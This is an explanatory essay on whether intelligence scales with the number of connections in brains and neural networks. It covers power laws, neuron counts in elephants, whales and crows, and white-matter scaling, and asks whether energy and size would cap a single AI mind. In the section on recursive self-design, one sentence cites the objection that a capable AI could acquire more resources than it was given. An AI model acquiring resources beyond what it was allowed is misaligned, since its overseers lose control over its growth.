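# Does intelligence scale with the number of connections, and would energy and size cap a single AI mind?

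## Why might a single AI mind stop growing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code are networks of many simple units. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), much of their recent improvement has come from making these networks larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Some forecasters expect one system to grow until it far exceeds any human mind, while others argue that a single mind must stop growing at some size because the links between its parts would take up too many resources. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) argues that if energy is a major constraint on thinking, it also limits which predictions about machine minds are plausible.

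The argument for a stop has four steps, and different writers supply different ones.

1. Intelligence depends on the number of connections in a network.
2. Each doubling of capability takes more than a doubling of connections.
3. Connections cost energy, space and time.
4. So one mind eventually stops growing, and many smaller minds do better than a larger one.

Step 4 contains two conclusions, and neither follows from the earlier steps without further assumptions.

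### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends electrical pulses to other cells. It typically has a long tail called the axon, which branches at its end into synapses. These are the points of contact with other cells. Each synapse is a connection, meaning a link through which one unit of a network influences another.

An artificial neural network loosely copies this arrangement. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the products and passes on a result. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, which Our World in Data compares to adjustable knobs. Most parameters set the strength of a connection, so a parameter's nearest biological counterpart is a synapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* instead treats parameters as a rough stand-in for neurons. A human brain has roughly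 100 billion neurons and well over 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which is more than the brain's number of neurons but less than one five-hundredth of its number of synapses.

Training sets the network's parameters. A computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one; four tokens make about three English words), measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this a great many times. The average error is the model's loss. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce text, one token at a time. Training and running the model both use compute, the number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP.

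It is not obvious why more connections should make a network more intelligent. Extra storage is probably not the reason, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten, because a person who has practised thousands of IQ-test patterns will still lose to a genius who has seen far fewer. A more promising explanation, according to the post, is that a network with more adjustable parts can imitate a wider range of patterns, just as many short straight lines fit a curve better than five do. A small network must also represent several concepts with the same units, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. These explanations account well for why a tiny network fails, but not for how fast ability grows once a network is large.

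Step 3 is better supported. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reported in 2011 that communication uses 80 percent of the energy in the human cortex. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Computer chips have a similar problem. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physics of computation, describes both chips and brains as mostly wiring by volume.

### How many connections does a doubling take?

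Step 2 is a claim about a growth rate, and the usual way to write such a rate is a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor, whatever the starting point. Let C be capability, meaning measured performance on some stated task, N the number of connections, and k a constant:

C = k × N^a

If the network grows from N₁ to N₂, the constant cancels and capability changes by the factor (N₂/N₁)^a. Capability doubles when that factor equals 2, which gives the general rule:

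N₂/N₁ = 2^(1/a)

| Exponent a | Connections needed to double capability | Gain in capability from doubling connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 100% |
| 1/2 | 4 times as many | 41% |
| 1/10 | 1,024 times as many | 7% |

Step 2 holds exactly when a is below 1. Each doubling of capability multiplies the number of connections needed by the same factor, so ten doublings take about a million times as many connections if a = 1/2, and only two doublings take that many if a = 1/10. The exponents that researchers have fitted to language models are well below 1, though they mostly describe loss rather than success at tasks.

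Counting possible links is one way to see why the exponent might be 1/2. Each of n units can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. That makes 499,500 pairs for 1,000 units and 1,999,000 for 2,000 units, slightly more than four times as many. If every unit had to link to every other, and capability rose in proportion to the number of units, doubling capability would take about four times the connections.

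Both conditions are demanding, and brains do not meet the one about links. A hundred billion neurons have about 5 × 10^21 possible pairs, so a brain with that many neurons and 100 trillion synapses has about one synapse for every 50 million pairs. A network that keeps 1,000 links per unit needs only twice as many links when it doubles its units. A growing mind can therefore leave most pairs unconnected and avoid much of the resource use that full connection would require.

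### Diminishing returns, price and ceiling

When people say that growth "stops", they can mean any of three things.

*Diminishing returns* means that each addition adds less than the one before. Suppose a = 1/2 and the score is the square root of the number of connections in billions. A network of 100 billion connections scores 10. Another 100 billion raise the score by 4.1 points to 14.1, and 100 billion more raise it by 3.2 points to 17.3. The gains keep shrinking, but every addition still raises the score.

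*An unaffordable price* means that the next step is possible but nobody will pay for it. If a = 1/10 and cost is proportional to the number of connections, doubling the capability of a $1 million network raises its cost to about $1 billion, and doubling it again raises the cost to about $1 trillion. Most builders would stop before that. If better hardware then made connections a hundred times cheaper, the $1 trillion network would cost about $10 billion, and somebody might build it.

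A *hard ceiling* is a level that no amount of input can pass. Suppose a network with N billion connections scores 100 × N/(N + 50). It would score 50 with 50 billion connections, 90 with 450 billion and 99 with 4,950 billion, but it would not reach 100 at any size.

A power law with a positive exponent has no ceiling. A network can reach any target C* with (C*/k)^(1/a) connections, which is a finite number, though it may be extremely large. Steps 1–3 therefore don't establish a ceiling without a further condition, such as a curve that flattens or a physical limit on the number of connections.

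Physics does set limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) discusses bounds comparable to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and describes them as reference points far beyond current hardware. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) assumes that physical laws limit any thinking machine, but finds no reason to think that human intelligence is near a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above the human level.

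Some proposed ceilings reflect how much energy a larger AI mind would need, rather than what is possible in principle. In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) base their "hard limit" on the energy use of present-day chips, and they say they don't think such a system is impossible in principle. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin was more careful about brains, telling Scientific American that he doubted brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light and thought diminishing returns more likely.

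A fixed budget can also produce a ceiling. Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* is about designing minds rather than enlarging one, but its arithmetic uses the same exponent of 1/2. Suppose a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, and an AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it. Naam calculates that the AI could design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19 percent more intelligent again, and the series levels off at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

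These figures hold if every generation has the same time and hardware as the original team. If each AI had twice as long, the series would reach at most four times the first AI's intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to Naam and others, objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, whereas a capable AI could acquire more.

### The scale decides what counts as a doubling

All of this assumes that "twice the capability" means something. Speed is easy to double, but quality of thought has no agreed unit. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a factor. Writers who take superintelligence seriously also accept this point. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that it is not.

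Even in chess, where ability has a well-defined measure, how fast it grows depends on the scale used. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time. A 2018 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Each doubling of the inputs therefore added a roughly constant number of Elo points, which is slower growth than any power law.

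But only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so "twice the Elo" doesn't mean anything. The odds of beating a fixed opponent, however, can double. Suppose each doubling of the inputs adds 50 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point gain multiplies the odds by 1.33 at any level of play. The odds then grow in proportion to the inputs raised to the power of about 0.42, so doubling the odds takes 5.3 times the inputs.

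Long tasks show a sharper contrast. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of many steps in which a single error means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

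H = ln(1/2)/ln(p)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, the task length H is about 69 steps. It rises to 138 steps at 99.5 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore increases task length tenfold, even though accuracy rises by only 0.9 points and is close to its maximum of 100 percent. The formula sets no upper limit on task length.

The formula is idealised, but Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments in which models looked up numbers in a supplied table and kept a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still kept going for many more steps, even when the smaller models were nearly perfect on the first step. So a flat score on short questions is weak evidence that making models larger has stopped helping.

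### One mind or many copies

The boundary of a single mind is clear enough for an animal but needs a definition for an AI, because an operator can copy a model's parameters onto many machines (*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, 2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires.

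*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates for what the mind of an AI is, including the model as an abstract function and the hardware that runs it. A third is the model as it takes part in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. A fourth is a thread, which follows a conversation even when the conversation switches models. Hardware makes a poor boundary because successive turns of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip can process many conversations at once.

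Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance among these candidates, though they also find two views that involve a model's persona promising. They favour it because, within a conversation, each new token draws directly on internal states that the model computed for earlier tokens. In Meta's mid-sized model Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier states, each carrying 128 numbers. Separate copies that exchange written messages share far less information.

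Here, a single mind means a system whose parts share information fully and quickly enough to work on one problem as one reasoner. One conversation running across a thousand chips can meet this definition if the chips exchange information quickly enough. Separate conversations with the same model count as separate minds, even though they use identical parameters.

This matters for the second conclusion in step 4, which has its own supporters. Contraptions' *massed muddler intelligence* favours scaling AI as far as possible but rejects "monolithic" scaling. A comment under the forum post *Argument for a powerful AI being unlikely* attributes a related view to the economist Robin Hanson, that distributed networks of intelligence, such as economies, are more likely than a single node that grows to extreme intelligence.

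Suppose again that a = 1/2. With the same total number of connections, a builder can run either one network of capability 2 or four copies of a network of capability 1. The four copies can do four separate jobs at once if each job is within a single copy's ability. But if one job needs capability 2, they may fail however long they work, unless they can divide it. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a collective is good at tasks that break into parallel parts, but that it usually has higher communication overhead. Whether smaller minds do better therefore depends on the work as well as the exponent.

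## Are animals and people with more neurons and connections more intelligent?

The first step of the argument is that intelligence depends on the number of connections in a network. Biologists have tested closely related claims for decades, mostly using brain size and more recently numbers of neurons, because synapses are much harder to count. Animals with larger brains or more neurons tend to score better on some tests. But there are large exceptions, and how much they weaken the claim depends partly on which method of counting neurons one trusts.

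### How researchers count neurons

Nobody can count billions of cells one by one, so researchers estimate the total from a sample. In stereology, they slice the brain, use a microscope to count the cells inside small boxes at random positions, and multiply the average density by the volume of the tissue.

A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the tissue into a liquid before counting. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers grind blocks of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells and leaves their nuclei floating free. They dye the nuclei to make them visible, shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count those in a few tiny samples, and multiply by the total volume. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.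 Neurons are packed far more densely in some parts of a brain than in others, which can distort counts from slices but not from a well-mixed liquid.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, somewhat fewer than the familiar figure of 100 billion. Only 16.3 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Almost all the rest, about 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking.

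### Brain size and test scores across species

Larger animals usually have larger brains, partly because they have larger bodies to run. The traditional way to correct for this is the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the typical brain mass for its body size. People have the highest EQ, at 7 to 8, but the order below them is odd. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the African elephant's EQ of 1.3 is about the same as a squirrel's, and that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible.

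Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, tested such measures on primates. According to Discover's *what are the smartest primates*, he reviewed hundreds of earlier studies, sorted them into nine kinds of task, and ranked 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Very few genera did well on one kind of task and badly on another. Great apes ranked at the top and lemurs near the bottom.

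Deaner and his colleagues then tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted this ranking. Whole-brain size predicted it well, as did the size of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. Measures that corrected for body size did not predict it well, according to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* (2007). Deaner still thought some correction was probably necessary. Otherwise, he said, it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women on average but there are no consistent sex differences in IQ.

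*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest experimental comparison, in which MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches it being moved to another, and fails if it still searches the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted success.

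*The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that we can learn little from MacLean's result about how self-control evolved, because self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Both of MacLean's tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement.

The correlation also differs between groups of animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task. Brain size correlated with scores among them (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71), where p is the probability of seeing a correlation this strong by chance if none existed. The result for other mammals is weaker evidence against brain size than it seems, because the task can't separate abler species from the rest if every species in the group is guessing.

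Even a consistent correlation would be hard to interpret. *Whatever you want*, a paper on conflicting results in this field, reports that body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the differences in brain size among primates. Any trait that goes with a large body therefore also goes with a large brain. One such trait is a long life, and Deaner's co-author Carel van Schaik suggested that long-lived animals have more to gain from being flexible. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* acknowledges that virtually all of the evidence is correlational.

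Absolute brain size is not always the best predictor of performance either. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* summarises a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a puzzle box. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* adds that species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better.

### Elephants, whales and crows

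The number of neurons in the whole brain doesn't determine intelligence, or elephants would be far ahead of people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human average, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had more than twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. The team suggests that the enormous cerebellum processes signals from the trunk or from elephants' very low-pitched calls.

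They conclude that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. This may well be right, but they had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best correlate. The elephant is evidence against that earlier proposal, and it would support the cortical version more strongly if they had proposed that version before they had the elephant data.

The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, also looked like a counterexample to the cortical version of the claim. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology on the brains of ten animals from a hunt in the Faroe Islands and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human number by the same method. The gap looks wider when the whale estimate is compared with the 16 billion that a different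 method, the fractionator, gives for people. If the whale estimate is correct, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people outperform whales on the tasks people care about.

A recount of neurons in another whale species casts serious doubt on this figure. An earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the northern minke whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut the cortex from the right half of one minke whale's brain into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in every block with the fractionator, and doubled the result to get 3.2 billion. This fits the pattern for even-toed hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land, and the same pattern predicts only about 3 billion for a pilot whale. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* had already argued that whales would probably follow this pattern.

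| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion (stereology: 12.8 billion) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1–4.6 kg | no count | 37.2 billion by stereology, about 3 billion by prediction |

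Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. But the random sampling error in a count of 198 is only about 7 percent. A twelvefold error would need a systematic cause, such as samples that came mostly from densely packed parts of the cortex.

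The recount covers half of one brain, and the team did not recount a pilot whale. It has nevertheless led critics of the cortical hypothesis, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, to withdraw their argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but no superior abilities. They do so in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025). The pilot whale's count of 37 billion cortical neurons is therefore a poor basis for rejecting the link between cortical neurons and intelligence, at least until somebody recounts them.

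Brain size does not easily explain the high scores of crows and their relatives, which have small brains. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three birds match great apes at holding back a movement. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size did predict scores among the birds, even though they performed as well as primates with much larger brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that after a study with more bird species, absolute brain size no longer looked like the best predictor across distantly related groups.

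Neuron numbers may explain this. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* attributes the crows' success to the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex. Crows have about as many neurons there as primates with much larger brains.

Few studies have directly tested whether animals with more neurons are more intelligent. Caspar and colleagues know of only one that used measured neuron counts and accounted for shared ancestry, which matters because closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. It found that birds with more neurons invent more ways of feeding in the wild. The link held for both absolute and relative neuron numbers. Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts matter, but consider them one factor among many and too noisy to predict what a given species can do.

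People have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans. If cortical neurons are the right measure, animal comparisons give some support to a link between neurons and intelligence, but no value for the exponent. They don't show that a doubling greatly increases intelligence, which would contradict the second step of the argument, because people also have language, schooling and thousands of years of accumulated culture. No test puts people and apes on a scale where "twice the capability" has a clear meaning.

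### Differences among people

Comparing people with one another removes the differences between species and allows much better tests. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. It also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished, which would inflate the average. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) avoided that problem with an analysis registered in advance. Among 13,608 British adults, it found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), after allowing for age, sex, height and social background.

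The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, which is about 6 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second. If both quantities follow bell curves and you pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 56 to 58 percent of the time.

A correlation of this size could have several causes. A larger brain might help people reason, or good health and nutrition in childhood might improve both brain growth and test scores. Learning also changes the brain. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites studies in which six months of literacy training altered the white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) of adults who had never learned to read. It also notes that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while human biology stayed the same. So large gains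 on intelligence tests don't require more neurons.

Volume is also only a stand-in for the number of neurons. Caspar and colleagues argue that if more neurons improve thinking, the effect should appear within a species, but they find mixed results. Results from guppies bred for larger brains support the idea, while those from laboratory mice do not. In people, indirect measures of neuron numbers suggest a moderate effect that differs markedly between the sexes.

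### Neurons and connections are different things

The argument about a single AI mind concerns connections, and we can infer little about those from a neuron count. The isotropic fractionator can't count synapses because the grinding and detergent destroy them. The usual figure for the human brain, well over 100 trillion synapses, is only a rough order of magnitude. 100 trillion synapses across 86 billion neurons would average a little under 1,200 per neuron, but neurons differ so much in size and shape that this average is a poor guide to any particular kind.

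The cortical hypothesis explains the elephant by counting neurons, and the explanation might fail if one counted synapses. A milligram of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies, contains about 3,700 neurons in the elephant cortex and 21,000 in the human cortex. From this low density, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that elephant cortical neurons, including all their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. A larger neuron has more room for synapses. If each elephant neuron had only three times as many synapses as a human one, the two cortices would have about the same number of connections.

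Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, treats the complexity of the cortex's circuits as a measure of intelligence. He attributes the expansion of the primate cortex mainly to long-distance fibres rather than to extra neurons. That makes connections a plausible basis for intelligence, but he assumes the link. Testing it directly would require comparing synapse counts with scores on the same tasks.

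### Is the design more important than the number?

Werbos and Wack reject the idea that brains become more intelligent by adding more of the same parts. They propose four levels of brain design, represented by rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins). In their theory, each level has a different way of sending feedback through the brain so that the animal can learn from the results of its actions. Rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching others, helped by mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Humans can act out past experience for others, first in gesture and later in language. Cetaceans have a rebuilt cortex.

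They say they are ranking designs, not cognition, so they place whales above people without claiming that whales are more intelligent.

Some of the evidence they cite is solid. In 2021 Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured one type of cortical neuron in ten mammal species, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. In nine of them, species with larger neurons had more ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical signals, in each patch of membrane. As a result, a given volume of cortex had the same total capacity for electrical current across these species. Human neurons had far fewer channels than expected from this pattern. In 2018 Beaulieu-Laroche and other colleagues had found that individual branches of a human neuron can respond more independently than those in other species, which may let one cell do work that would otherwise take several.

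Werbos and Wack offer their own theory of what these findings mean for intelligence. They say only that humans "may" have used the energy saved on ion channels for long-distance wiring. Their main evidence for the feedback mechanism is Werbos's own analysis of another laboratory's recordings, in which neurons fired in a cycle of about 153 milliseconds. As the theory predicts, the second half of each cycle looked more like the first half in reverse than like a repeat of it. Werbos and Wack acknowledge that this result still needs to be replicated in other brain areas and species.

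The evidence is weakest for the cetacean level. Werbos and Wack acknowledge that nobody has recorded a whale's or dolphin's brain activity during complex behaviour. They also repeat the figure of 37 billion neurons for the pilot whale without mentioning the 2025 recount of the minke whale. They say cetaceans completely lack the cortical layer that receives most sensory input in land mammals, whereas Mortensen and colleagues describe it as absent or very poorly developed.

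Gradual trends are also hard to reconcile with a theory of separate levels. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites an analysis in which brain size correlated with tool use, social learning and innovation across both mammals and birds. This doesn't refute the theory, though, because size could still matter within each level.

A brain's design and its number of neurons are hard to separate, because the design affects how many neurons fit. In most mammals, neurons become larger and sparser as the cortex gains more of them. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that primates largely avoid this loss of density, which is how the human cortex can hold about three times as many neurons as an elephant's with half the mass. An engineer who wanted to copy this would have to improve the design before enlarging it. The animal evidence gives no reason to expect the same gains from enlarging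 an unchanged design.

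## What limits the size of a biological brain?

A larger brain needs more wiring, its signals have further to travel, and the animal has to eat more. Long-distance wiring grows faster than the tissue it connects, as the argument for a size limit requires, but energy use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Biologists have also proposed a maximum size for a primate brain, though that maximum depends heavily on the assumption that the brain's design stays the same.

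### Long-distance wiring outgrows the tissue it connects

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared mammals of different sizes. They found that the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows disproportionately faster than that of grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and local wiring. When both axes of the graph are logarithmic, species from the pygmy shrew to the elephant fall close to a straight line. Its slope is 1.23, according to a summary of the study, *paper a day* (2006). A straight line on such a graph is a power law, and the slope is its exponent:

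W = k × G^1.23

Here W is the volume of white matter, G is the volume of grey matter and k is a constant. Doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by 2^1.23, or about 2.35. A thousandfold increase in grey matter comes with about 4,900 times as much white matter.

This superlinear growth is in the volume of wiring, not the number of connections. Karbowski (2014) reports in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* that a cubic centimetre of adult cortex contains roughly 500 billion synapses, and that this density shows no clear trend with brain size. Doubling the grey matter therefore roughly doubles the synapses but multiplies the white matter by 2.35, which leaves about 17 percent more long-distance wiring per synapse.

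Several later measurements give a lower exponent. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports 1.18 in 18 species of monkeys and apes. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, measured 1.16, although they describe the exponent as close to 4/3 in their discussion. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, found 1.10 in 14 primates, but the margin of error just includes 1, which would mean proportional growth.

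There may also be no single law relating white matter to grey matter in all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and concluded that the relationship differs among them. Ardesch and colleagues note that white matter does not outgrow grey matter among even-toed hoofed animals such as deer and giraffes. White matter commonly does outgrow grey matter, but how much depends on the kind of brain.

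### The same number of neurons takes less room in a primate

Rodent and primate brains differ greatly in how they add neurons, but comparing volumes alone doesn't show this. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) compared five rodents, from the mouse to the capybara, with a set of primates that ranged up to the baboon. White matter grew with grey matter at similar rates in the two groups, with exponents of 1.25 and 1.18. But the volume of the cortex grew as the number of its neurons to the power of 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates.

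The table converts the exponents that Ventura-Antunes and colleagues report into the effect of one doubling.

| When the number of cortical neurons doubles | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the cortex, including its white matter | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Volume of white matter | 4.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Average cross-section of axons in white matter | 1.25 times | no clear change |
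| Share of neurons connected through white matter | no clear change | 10% lower |
| Average travel time of signals in white matter | 1.46 times | 1.14 times |

The two volumes were measured directly, and the values in the other rows were estimated from a model of how the cortex grows. Much of the difference comes from neuron size, which increases with the number of neurons in rodents but hardly at all in primates.

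In the study, one half of a capybara's cortex had 153 million neurons in about 22 cubic centimetres, while one half of an owl monkey's had 200 million in less than 5. If the rodent trend continued far beyond the capybara, a rodent cortex with as many neurons as a human one would fill about 31 litres, compared with a little over one litre in people. That extrapolation is untested, but it shows how much the volume needed for another neuron depends on the brain's design.

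Ventura-Antunes and colleagues also estimate the computing capacity of white matter, which they measure, in effect, as the number of neurons connected through it divided by the time signals take to cross it. This capacity grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.45 in rodents and 0.65 in primates, so doubling it takes about 4.7 times as many neurons in rodents and 2.9 times as many in primates. The returns diminish in both groups, but neither curve has a ceiling. However, the estimate describes how quickly a brain can exchange signals, and nobody has checked it against animals' performance on tasks.

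### Large brains leave most neurons unconnected

A human brain connects only a tiny share of its possible pairs of neurons, and Karbowski's figures for the cortex show that the share is much larger in a small brain. A human cortical neuron has about 30,000 synapses and some 20 billion possible partners, so it can connect to at most 1.5 in a million of them. A mouse's cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses and 10 million possible partners, so it can connect to at most 7 in 10,000. Karbowski describes the human share as about 1,000 times smaller, but these figures give about 470. The synapse counts are rough, so only the order of magnitude matters.

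The share of other neurons that each neuron can reach falls as the cortex grows, because the number of possible partners grows faster than the number of synapses per neuron. If a primate's cortex doubles in volume, the number of synapses also doubles, because their density stays the same. Neurons become slightly sparser, so their number grows by only 84 percent. Each neuron then has 9 percent more synapses but 84 percent more possible partners, so the share it can reach falls by about 41 percent. In rodents, where neurons thin out faster, the share falls by only about 16 percent.

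Connecting every neuron to every other would take an impractical amount of tissue. Twenty billion neurons would need 4 × 10^20 synapses, which at the usual density would fill 800 cubic metres of grey matter, not counting white matter.

The parts of a brain can be sparsely connected without being isolated. Karbowski estimated that the average area of a mouse's cortex connects directly to 30 percent of the other areas, compared with about 8 percent in people. This fourfold difference is far smaller than the corresponding difference for individual neurons. A message between two areas still passes through only about one other area on average. Networks with dense local links and a few long shortcuts, which network scientists call small worlds, often have this property.

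Brain scans give mixed evidence on what happens to long connections in larger brains. Ardesch and colleagues used diffusion MRI to infer the paths of nerve fibres from the movement of water in the brain. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and detected connections between 52 percent of the pairs in the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, but only 31–37 percent in great apes, including humans. Connections longer than a fifth of the brain's length made up 63 percent of the total in the galago and 40 percent in humans.

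The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, also did not grow in proportion to the cortex. Each square centimetre of its cross-section served 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago and 211 in humans. This result depends less on fibre tracing, because the researchers measured the bundle on ordinary scans.

In Puxeddu and colleagues' scans of 201 animals, larger brains had more distinct modules, which are groups of regions with many connections among themselves and fewer to the rest of the brain. In larger brains, the longest connections were also more likely to run between modules rather than within them, and nearby regions had a greater advantage in communication. This fits a brain in which most communication is local and long fibres mainly link modules.

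The two studies are harder to reconcile on total connectivity. Puxeddu and colleagues cite earlier work on the same collection of scans, which found that overall connectivity stays about constant across mammals, but Ardesch and colleagues found a decline among primates. Diffusion MRI can miss real fibres and trace false ones, and the primate study included only one animal from most of its monkey species. The evidence for sparser connection is therefore much stronger for individual neurons, where it follows from simple counts, than for whole regions.

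### Faster axons take up more space

Axons get longer as a brain grows, so signals take longer to arrive unless they travel faster. Brains can speed them up with thicker axons or with myelin, a fatty sheath around the axon. According to Karbowski, signal speed grows roughly in proportion to diameter in axons with myelin, but only as the square root of diameter in bare ones.

Axons must be thicker to carry signals faster. To double its speed, a myelinated axon needs twice the diameter, which gives it four times the cross-section. A bare axon needs four times the diameter, which gives it sixteen times the cross-section. A thicker axon also uses more energy, because it has more membrane across which it must pump ions to stay ready to fire. Karbowski estimates that doubling the speed of the bare axons in grey matter would quadruple that tissue's energy use if nothing else changed.

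If a brain grows to eight times its volume and keeps its shape, every distance within it doubles. Each myelinated axon must then be twice as long, and also twice as thick to keep signal delays the same, so it takes up eight times the volume. The original axons fill all the extra white matter, leaving no room for new ones unless white matter takes up a larger share of the brain. A brain that gains neurons must therefore have a larger share of white matter, longer delays, or a smaller fraction of neurons with long-distance connections.

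Karbowski reports that the average diameter of axons in white matter rises only weakly with brain size, and that most of the rise comes from the thickest 5 percent. Hofman cites measurements in which the fastest axons cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. A large brain can thus keep a few thick, fast axons for urgent signals while its other signals take longer. Folding also shortens the axons between distant parts of the cortical sheet by bringing those parts closer together.

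Longer delays may also change how a brain divides its work. In the 1990s, James Ringo and colleagues proposed that the two halves of a large brain should work more independently because waiting for signals from the other side takes too long. They trained artificial networks to tell patterns apart, with some imitating small brains and others large ones, then removed the links between each network's halves. The small-brain network lost more of its performance, which suggests it had relied more on those links.

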